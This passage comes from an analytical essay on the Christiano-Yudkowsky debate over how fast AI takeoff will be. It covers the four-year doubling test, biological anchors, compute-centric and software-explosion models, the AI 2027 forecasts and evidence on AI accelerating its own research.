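Christiano's mechanism requires a crowded field, a kind of performance that people will pay for, and progress that comes from many small contributions. The board game Go was not a crowded field. Before DeepMind took it up, one programmer had written most of Zen, a leading Go program. Christiano says that a jump like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory replaces an individual at the frontier, and that even this jump was worth only a few years of progress. Yudkowsky objected that companies had been investing billions in better software at the time. In the conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano answered that investment in software as a whole does not predict that a team will fail to make progress at Go.

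He expected AI to be a far more crowded field by the time of takeoff. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before then. If total spending had been only $100 billion and then rose to $1 trillion in a single year, he said, his view would be closer to Yudkowsky's. Such a sudden increase could pay for many improvements at once, much as DeepMind's budget did in Go.

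One firm can stay well ahead even in a crowded field. Christiano estimated that Nvidia was selling its graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, at ten times their cost. Yudkowsky called this a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Christiano explained that competitors had little to gain from challenging Nvidia's lead while most buyers were gamers, and he expected the lead to shrink. He admitted that he had already been wrong to expect Google to compete harder for this market.

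The second condition matters because competition smooths only the performance people compete over. Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive technology might be no big improvement on popular tasks, but get better much faster than its rivals at some task few people cared about. Forecasters would then get no warning from existing trends. Christiano thought this unlikely for AI, because a method that helps with general problem-solving should also help with the tasks people already use machine learning for.

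A single large discovery would violate the third condition. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. But he thinks AI applications have so far depended relatively little on key insights, and he asked for counterexamples. Yudkowsky offered the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano replied that transformers had helped significantly but were not a huge jump compared with the gains from building larger models. He conceded that he had only one graph in mind, so the evidence for this part of his case is thin.

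Gradual change also depends on people being free to use each improvement as it arrives. Christiano said that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. AI could improve smoothly in the meantime and still cause a sudden change when people began using it for research.

### The four-year test

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff also serves as a test of his forecast. A complete four-year doubling of world output must end before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, the test would be almost impossible to fail, because any one-year doubling lies inside a four-year period in which output has at least doubled. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes.

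If output grows at a constant annual rate *g*, it doubles in *T* years when (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so

*g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Time to double | Annual growth |
| --- | --- |
| 25 years (roughly the present rate) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The test is therefore whether the world economy will grow by an average of about 19 per cent a year for four years before it grows by 100 per cent in a single year. No such four-year doubling has happened yet. Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed a possible earlier sign, growth of 10 per cent in a single year. Christiano thought this very likely to happen before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but he agreed that 10 per cent growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

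Christiano once believed that a failure of his test would have no plausible historical precedent. AI Impacts examined one set of estimates of past world output and found two exceptions, both around the adoption of farming. In each, output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted the correction, though he suspected that better data would make those accelerations look less abrupt. The exceptions weaken the base-rate argument for slow takeoff, because the arrival of farming is one of the few past events comparable in size to an AI takeoff.

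The test also measures economic effects, which can lag behind AI's abilities, so it can fail without any jump in ability. The result depends on timing too, because if superintelligence were only three years away, a four-year doubling could finish first only if it had already begun. Christiano said he would have been wrong if changes on the scale of rebuilding the solar system came as early as 2025, since that would violate some of his assumptions.

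A transition that passed the test could still be dangerous. If the economy doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, it would be eight times as large after seven years. Christiano expects people to see that AI is transforming the world and to have some time to try out safety methods and write policy. But he warns that they will have only a few years and could easily fail if they have not prepared. He wants people to plan for a world that is already changing wildly. He thinks his opponents instead imagine a world like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

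A slow takeoff may also create a danger that a fast one avoids. If one safe system gets far ahead, it may be able to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. In a slower transition, several superintelligent systems may coexist, and the safe ones would have to compete successfully with any unsafe ones. Christiano agreed that neither situation is strictly easier, and added that a plan designed for only one of them will probably work badly in a messier real world.

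### Whether smoothness is only a default

Yudkowsky's main complaint about "Takeoff Speeds" was that it treated smooth progress as the default. He thought the essay showed only that each argument for a jump might fail, and then returned to this assumption. Someone could write the opposite essay, starting with fast takeoff as the default and finding possible flaws in every argument for a slow one. This is a fair criticism of the essay's structure, since most of it consists of replies to arguments for a jump. But Christiano does make a positive argument, that competition produces the worse version first, and he can also appeal to base rates.

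Rohin Shah defended the use of base rates in a group discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues held in late September 2021. If new discoveries in a great many fields very rarely have a large immediate impact, Shah thought it reasonable to infer that something unknown makes such impacts rare, and to expect it to apply to AI as well. If one technology in 20 had made a sudden leap in impact, he would start with a probability of about 5 per cent for AI and change it only if he learned something that set AI apart. He did not see why the human brain should be a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

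Rob Bensinger accepted this form of argument but thought it was weak evidence here. He said that most shops don't sell books, but this shouldn't make someone already in a bookshop doubt that it has the book they want. Because general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans, he thought forecasters should study how intelligence works. He thought the small impact of the first telescope and the first steam engine hardly mattered.

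Their disagreement is about whether AI should be compared with other technologies or with the human brain, and more examples of past technologies would not settle it. Bensinger objected to very low probabilities, such as 5 per cent, for AGI appearing unexpectedly, but said that 25 per cent would not have puzzled him. Christiano's probability of one in three for a fast takeoff was not far from that, and he gave perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky imagines.

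### The Wright brothers, start-ups and the edges of a field

Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers as a counterexample to the crowded-field argument. Many people were spending money on better ways to travel in 1903, but very little of that money went to the approach that produced the aeroplane. A reader's table in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* also lists the Wrights' work as a plausible "big" discontinuity. Christiano replied that the first aeroplane had little practical value. Engineers had to improve it greatly before it was important, and aviation became more like an industry as they did. He thought this lack of practical value also explained why so few people had worked on flight before.

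Christiano based this reply on two observations, that valuable things usually take a lot of work and that larger rewards usually attract more people. He considered the first a strong fact about technology and the second a slightly weaker one about society. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take much work, but said Christiano's argument also required AGI to cost something like $100 billion, several groups to invest $10 billion first, and that smaller sum to buy much of the benefit. Yudkowsky pointed out that core research teams often do not work well beyond about 50 people, so more money might not produce proportionally more progress.

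He thought these premises left no room for what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, important facts that people could discover but few yet know. If a secret path to AGI existed, one company could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million. Yudkowsky argued that a world without such secrets would have had vaccine factories ready when Covid-19 appeared, because investors would have foreseen the profits. In the same group discussion, Christiano said that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work. He also thought that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of work.

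Start-ups sometimes beat companies with far more money, which raises a similar problem, but the famous ones are a selected sample. If start-ups as a whole earned 100 per cent a year while other investments earned 5, that would be strong evidence against an efficient, crowded market, whereas 10 per cent after counting all the failures would look like an ordinary reward for risk. Christiano says that start-ups which make rapid, unpredictable progress towards a technological goal account for a very small share of technological progress by any measure. The four-year test also concerns the whole world economy, and a company worth a few billion dollars is a tiny part of it.

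A harder objection is that anyone can redraw a field's boundary after a jump. Flight was fairly crowded in 1903 if one counts balloons and airships, but almost empty if one counts only machines heavier than air. If a small team reached AGI with a new method, a gradualist could say that AI was crowded but the new method was not. If gradualists can always reply this way, no jump would ever count against the theory. Averaging over a wide field reduces the problem, because jumps in its parts partly cancel out. But someone has to weight the parts, and a part that looks minor beforehand may turn out to have most of the impact.

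Christiano's reply, which does not depend on where the boundary lies, is that a new technology usually begins worse than the one it will replace. In small fields nobody may notice it until it moves ahead, but in large ones people usually invest heavily well before then. He gives solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. A forecaster can plot the old and new technologies as two continuous curves and estimate when they will cross. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, but unlikely within five.

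This makes the theory easier to test, because a forecaster can record in advance who is working on each approach, how much they spend and how well it performs. But the warning may still be short. A new idea can change the rate of progress even if it causes no jump, and nobody can extrapolate a trend for an idea that doesn't exist yet. Much of the usual delay between an idea and a successful product also comes from building interfaces, getting regulatory approval and fitting the product into other systems. A dangerous AI acting on its own might need none of that work, so it could have large effects while still a prototype.

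## Quantitative models between theory and trend

Forecasting a date from Christiano's two curves requires estimating how fast each one rises. Since 2020, several groups have built semi-mechanistic models that attempt this. They take the structure from theory, such as an equation in which better AI speeds up AI research, and estimate the parameters from data. Each camp can use the models to see which parameter values the other would have to believe.

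### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the most influential early model at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her framework treats computing power as the main bottleneck. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, this lets a forecaster use a concrete quantity, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, as a proxy for a vaguer question about intelligence. In simplified form, transformative AI becomes affordable when

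spending on one run × operations per dollar × improvement in methods since 2020 ≥ operations needed with 2020 methods.

Cotra could extrapolate the quantities on the left from their histories, but she had to estimate the one on the right from biology because nobody has trained such a system. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds to grow up, so her lowest anchor is the 10^24 operations of a childhood. Her highest, about 10^41, is all the computation that animal nervous systems performed during evolution. The estimates in between are for training a neural network roughly as large as a brain. They depend heavily on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did, and in the version that requires the most computation, a single data point takes several years. Cotra assigned 90 per cent probability to these hypotheses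 together and 10 per cent to the possibility that all of them are far too low.

In Ajeya Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI is 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue that opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec's book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for about 2010 by comparing the speed of computers with that of the brain. Computers became fast enough on schedule, but strong AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky thought Cotra was repeating this mistake. He argued that brains and programs use their operations so differently that knowing how many a brain uses barely helps to estimate how many an AI would need. The number an AI needs also falls as researchers learn how to build AI, and biology can't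 be used to predict when they will learn it. He also distrusted predicted dates in general, because he thought people almost never get the timing of an invention right until it is about two years away, and often not even then.

He also complained that Cotra's dates were probably too late. New methods would make AI cheaper to train, so an estimate based on present methods is at best a loose upper limit. Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, he defended it as a way to narrow the range of reasonable dates. For example, if most of the anchors become affordable this century, somebody who expects AI to take much longer needs a particular reason.

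Later events partly support both sides. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting the current boom and being right about scaling, and finds that her assumptions mostly did better than her challengers'. But it no longer considers a date around the 2050s plausible, and most current estimates are between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Yudkowsky was therefore right about the direction of her error. The comparison with Moravec holds up less well, because his date was too early and Cotra's now looks too late.

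The forecast depends heavily on how quickly methods improve. Cotra assumed that the computing power needed for a given ability would halve every two to three years. If it halves every 2.5 years, a tenfold reduction takes more than eight years. Anson Ho and colleagues later estimated that the requirement for language models had been falling by two-thirds each year, which gives the same reduction in just over two years. An error of this size can move the forecast date by decades even if every biological anchor is correct.

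### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Cotra's model gives a date for transformative AI but says little about how suddenly it will arrive. Her colleague Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, used a similar framework to estimate this. He assumed that AI ability rises continuously with effective compute, which is the computing power of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. He then estimated how much more effective compute an AI needs to do all human jobs than to do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. If this gap is *G* orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by *v* orders of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts

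*G* / *v* years.

Davidson's best guess for *G* was about four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, crossing the gap would take four years. But an AI that can do a fifth of all jobs attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and software, so *v* increases during the crossing. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that Davidson estimated about three years for the crossing, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users enter their own parameters and see the effect.

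This result depends mainly on the size of the gap, *G*, which is also what Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees would address. Someone who thinks a small change separates limited from general intelligence can set *G* to one, and the same formula then gives a takeoff of a year or less. No historical trend provides a direct measurement of *G*, because nobody has yet observed an AI crossing the gap.

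Epoch AI extended the approach to the whole economy in 2025 with GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Its inputs include the effective compute needed for full automation and how easily one kind of work can replace another. One part of the model turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do, and a third combines the tasks into economic output, some of which pays for more chips and research. With the default settings, economic growth becomes several times faster than today's before AI can do every task. The amount of compute needed for full automation largely determines when this happens.

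GATE also assumes that investors know future returns and choose their spending accordingly. This makes optimal spending on AI far higher than what companies actually spend. The assumption also favours gradual change, because investors who foresee a change will pay for it in advance. This is a strong version of Christiano's claim about competition, so the model cannot provide independent evidence for that claim.

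### When software improves itself

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, studied a narrower possibility in 2025. Suppose AI takes over all the work of improving AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the research effort, and suppose that software grows according to

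(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* = *c* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β).

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder the next improvement becomes as software gets better.

With human researchers, *R* depends on hiring. With AI researchers, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so *R* is proportional to *S*. Substituting *S* for *R*, and absorbing the constant of proportionality into *c*, gives

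(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* = *c* · *S*^(λ − β).

The ratio *r* = λ/β measures the returns to research. When λ = 1, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with *S*, so growth accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, software grows exponentially. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down even though AI does all the research.

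In the same equation, doubling *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. With λ = 1, this factor is 2^(1/*r* − 1). The table shows the effect when the first doubling takes 6 months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time to twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
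| 0.8 | 1.19 | 148 months | 82 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 50 months |

For *r* = 1.2, the doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 6 / (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months. Without a ceiling, software efficiency would become infinite at that point. A real process would reach some limit first, and *r* will probably fall on the way as the best ideas run out.

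Like the earlier example of recursive self-improvement, this curve contains no jump. At *r* = 1.2, the first thousandfold improvement would take more than three years, and an observer could notice it during that time. If the first doubling took two weeks instead of six months, the whole process would take about four months at the same *r*. So *r* determines whether the feedback can sustain itself, but the speed of takeoff also depends on how fast software is improving when AI takes over.

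### Estimates of r

A researcher can estimate *r* from history if software has been growing at a roughly steady rate. In that case *R*^λ and *S*^β must grow equally fast, so *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025) reported estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges were very wide and included values below 1. They also warned that the available measures of research inputs and outputs are poor.

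Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with 1.2 in the middle. If equal ratios within this range are equally likely, *r* has a 58 per cent chance of exceeding 1. If the first doubling takes 6 months, a thousandfold improvement takes about 15 months when *r* is 3.6 and about 9,000 years when *r* is 0.4. They also varied the initial speed of research and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated a 60 per cent chance that an explosion in software would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same time.

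These probabilities are useful as a statement of what the researchers believe. But most of their spread comes from uncertainty about *r*, which more simulations can't reduce. The historical estimate also may not apply to a very large number of AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips, because the past data come from human researchers who were getting more chips every year.

### Whether chips would hold AI researchers back

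AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as to run. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that experiments took about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers may therefore fall far short of doubling research effort.

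In a simple model, research effort is *L*^α · *E*^(1 − α), where *L* is researchers' work and *E* is the computing power for experiments. If *E* stays constant while *L* rises in proportion to *S*, research effort rises only as *S*^α, and the condition for acceleration becomes α*r* > 1. At *r* = 1.2, α has to exceed 0.83. By one estimate, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training AI models. If α were also a third, *r* would have to exceed 3.

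Even in this formula, researchers can replace chips fairly easily. If each idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, additional researchers would soon be stuck waiting for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far one input can replace the other, using data on AI companies. They found that researchers and chips replace each other easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for experiments growing with the largest models. An explosion in software is plausible under the first result and very difficult under the second, and the data aren't yet enough to show which is right.

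Forethought's researchers responded to the worry about experiments by arguing that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that better researchers choose more informative experiments and learn more from small models. This is reasonable if results from small models carry over to large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that they often may not, because past improvements in training methods helped large models more than small ones. They estimated gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest.

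In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case in which AI ability equals min(*A*, *T*) · *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 10, ability rises until *A* reaches 10 and then stops at 100, however good the methods become. But they point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies kept building larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would look for other methods, and the old pattern might not continue.

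A slower feedback loop could relieve the shortage. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This could sustain an acceleration, but factories and power stations would limit its pace, and the result would look more like Christiano's takeoff than Yudkowsky's.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures model

Most of these models begin with computing power, but a timeline model published in April 2025 relied partly on a measured trend in what AI can do. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors released it with *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid takeoff. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need. The model extended the trend in time horizons to the point where AI could do the work of the best programmers, and added an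 allowance for AI speeding up its own development.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the model. One of his main targets was a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, because infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. He argued that the authors had little evidence for this curve and that it fitted the past data badly.

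He also found that the starting point hardly affected the forecast. In the same series, ten doublings take 6.5*T* and thirty take 9.6*T*. An AI whose present horizon was a million times shorter would need twenty more doublings. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the extra twenty would delay the result by only about 14 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on the present horizon, its main measurement.

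In response to titotal, the authors accepted that parts of the model were wrong and changed it. They defended the accelerating curve on theoretical grounds. They argued that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so the doublings must eventually speed up if such an AI is ever to exist. They also argued that an AI able to finish a one-year project needs few new skills to finish a two-year one. These are good reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they don't show that it has already begun or that 10 per cent is the right number. The authors added that their published forecasts also depended on their judgement about things outside the model.

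Their AI Futures model replaced this one at the end of 2025. In the model, coding work and computing power produce experiments, and research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, determines how much researchers learn from them. The results accumulate and make software more efficient, and the better AI then contributes more coding and better taste. The inputs include the time-horizon trend, estimates of how research responds to each factor, and the time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers. The last of these matters a great deal, but no experiment has measured it.

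The model's main outputs are dates for two milestones. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the first milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their medians for the second milestone about a year and a half earlier.

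Some of this change came from data, including a revised METR trend and tests of new AI systems. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the present horizon is one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours, and doublings take a constant time. Reaching three years then takes about 69 months at the old rate and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Reducing the requirement to one year saves another 6 months, but that reduction rests on his impression of a single AI system, which may well be sound but isn't a measurement. The two-year difference between his median and Lifland's also shows how much room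 the same model leaves for judgement.

### Whether the feedback is already self-sustaining

All these models describe a future in which AI does most of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues asked how close present systems are to the point where AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests. Their condition has the form

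*r* × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software growth) > 1.

For the first factor, they assumed that software efficiency and research inputs each grow threefold a year, which makes *r* about 1. For the last, they used Epoch's data on training compute and assumed that better software has the same effect as more chips. Doubling software efficiency then adds about 4.5 points. At *r* = 1, progress accelerates only if these points double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

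The middle factor is the hardest to measure, as METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) also emphasises. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated it from Anthropic's own reports. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that a newer system, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At this rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, but the condition requires research effort to double.

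The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and these figures are also the workers' own estimates. Faster engineering also doesn't necessarily speed up research by as much, because labour is only one input to research. This suggests that the true feedback is weaker than 9 per cent a point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The authors expect the effect to grow with ability, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

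The threshold depends on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. In the next table, research inputs always grow threefold a year, and only the growth rate of software efficiency varies.

| Software efficiency grows each year by a factor of | Implied *r* | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 15% |
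| 3.5 | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

The last row uses Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for all stages of training together. With this number, the 9 per cent estimate would already be above the threshold. The feedback may still not be self-sustaining, because research inputs have probably grown faster recently too, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by AI systems for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. But because one plausible substitution reverses the conclusion, the calculation is weak evidence that the threshold is still ahead. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

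Other company figures show that AI's role is growing, though they don't measure the feedback directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from people copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to agents writing entire files. The company also reports that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code need not mean more discoveries. In another Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the company's models from 2025. This is closer to the quantity in the equation, but it still doesn't give the number of extra discoveries.

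METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that a further 1 per cent speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that agents had made only small contributions so far. The contest is a narrow test, and an already optimised program leaves few easy improvements.

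*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the low branches. An impressive first harvest would be weak evidence of how long the robot can keep going. Improving some parts of AI development also yields limited gains. If two necessary processes each take half of the computing power, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. AI could therefore cause a burst of progress that ends when the remaining work is the kind it does badly.

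A burst might also stay within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. It could then speed up its own development for some time while most of the economy changes slowly. Christiano's four-year test would not detect this acceleration until it spread to the wider economy.

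### What the parameters leave out

The models make part of the dispute easier to resolve, because both sides can now make claims that future data could show to be wrong. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky could say only that returns on cognitive reinvestment seemed high. Cunningham and colleagues' product is a rough estimate of a similar quantity, and it is somewhat less than 0.6 with their preferred inputs. Someone who expects a software explosion soon now has to argue that *r* is well above 1, or that each new AI system helps researchers more than the surveys indicate. Someone who doesn't expect one can point to experiments that need chips.

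But these models leave out a large part of the disagreement. Davidson assumed that ability rises continuously with effective compute, and the other models use similarly smooth relations, so none of them can produce the jump that Yudkowsky expects from a missing ingredient. Their smooth results are not evidence against a discontinuity, because the modellers assumed smoothness. A small gap or a high *r* can produce some of the consequences of a jump, but not its lack of warning.

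The models therefore reduce the argument about speed to a few parameters but do little to settle the argument about discontinuity. The most useful missing data on speed would have to come from inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. More cheaply, a company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

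## Why the same evidence moves researchers differently

Data from inside the AI companies would reduce the disagreement about speed, but Christiano and Yudkowsky often draw opposite conclusions from facts they both accept. In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky spent two days trying to find out why, and AlphaGo was one of their test cases.

Christiano tried to measure how far ahead of trend AlphaGo's successor had been. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone, a rough unit of playing strength, each year from 1980 to 2015. On that scale he put the new program five or six years ahead. Yudkowsky suspected somebody had picked the unit in hindsight to make the result look predictable, and he preferred Elo ratings, the chess scale. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, but he repeated the calculation in Elo points. Programs had gained about 200 points a year,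 and the new one was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for faster hardware and for a measurement method that exaggerates large differences, he settled on a lead of about ten years.

His estimate had roughly doubled, but he still thought AlphaGo was poor evidence for a sudden jump in AI, because few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did. Yudkowsky cared more about how surprising AlphaGo's success was. He couldn't remember anyone in the field announcing a year beforehand that programs were about to beat professional players. A better graph of Go programs would not have settled this, because the two men disagreed about more general questions.

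| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which outcome needs a special argument? | A sudden break | Years of smooth, widespread growth before AGI |
| What is AGI like? | A large industry, such as semiconductors | A single invention, such as the first aeroplane |
| How much does human evolution count? | Little, because evolution was not aiming at usefulness | A great deal, because it shows what kinds of mind are possible |
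| What earns a theory trust? | Predictions made in advance | Explaining many known facts from a few causes |
| Which mistake is more worrying? | Trusting a theory that never risks being wrong | Expecting the future to be as orderly as the past looks in hindsight |

### Who has the default

Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought he was making the ordinary forecast. Christiano said that he expected AI to develop like computers, cars, trains, solar panels or almost anything else, while Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. He guessed that Yudkowsky also saw himself as expecting AI to resemble past technologies, but thought this implied a hard takeoff and that only an odd choice of what to extrapolate would give a soft one. Yudkowsky later remarked that each of them thought the present world looked much as it would if his own view were right.

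Christiano's trend extrapolation has the stronger case as the default forecast for the next few years, because Yudkowsky also expects most measured trends to continue in the short run. The case is weaker for the period when AI takes over AI research, because no past trend covers such a period.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano differed over whether AGI is more like a single innovation or more like a measure of performance across a whole industry. He said world output is smooth because it adds up a vast number of small things and because bottlenecks limit how much one improvement can move the total. He thought people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. Christiano accepted the distinction but denied choosing his cases to fit his view. He said he had looked at all the examples he could find, and he asked for one other than nuclear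 weapons that had the kind of impact Yudkowsky described.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about that week's stock market. Shares had fallen on news of trouble at Evergrande, a Chinese property company that Yudkowsky had read about several weeks earlier. He argued that if investors react so late in a market with so many participants, wise investment cannot make the effects of AI arrive early and smoothly. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen 1.5 per cent after drifting down 2.5 per cent over the previous two weeks, and he invited readers to draw whatever lesson they wanted.

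In "reference class tennis", each side answers the other's historical comparison with one that favours its own forecast, and there is no rule for when the exchange should end. Daniel Kokotajlo complained that the debate over sudden jumps in AI, including his own writing, contained far too much of this and far too little modelling of causes.

Kokotajlo also argued in 2021 that forecasters should stop using the term "outside view" and instead name the method they are using. People had stretched the term beyond base rates to cover extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to the majority and dismissing ideas that sound strange. Evidence for one of these methods does not support the others. For example, research on textbooks that were finished late does not justify rejecting a forecast about AI because it sounds like science fiction.

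One reader of the 2021 debate proposed using the cases in a reference class, which usually share some constraint, to judge how strongly that constraint limits outcomes. Christiano's cases share competition between investors, so a forecaster could examine how often investors have overlooked a large and visible opportunity. This is easier to study than whether AI resembles an aeroplane. The forecaster still has to judge whether competition in AI is equally strong, but spending figures can help.

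### What the human case shows

Yudkowsky thinks human evolution shows that minds are an exception to how technology has usually developed. But the two men also disagreed about what happened in that one case.

Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much of his view would change if humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. He answered that intelligence would be less frightening if larger brains predictably produced more of it, but he did not think they do. He argued that hominids must have had better mental algorithms, because elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours and large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than hominids could.

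Christiano thought that brain size, or at least more of the same changes already under way in primates, explained most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Brains grew at an accelerating rate in both birds and primates, which suggests that the unusual development began long before humans. He also extrapolated from the effect of brain size on intelligence among living people, which put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. He considered this estimate roughly right, but Yudkowsky thought it was plainly false.

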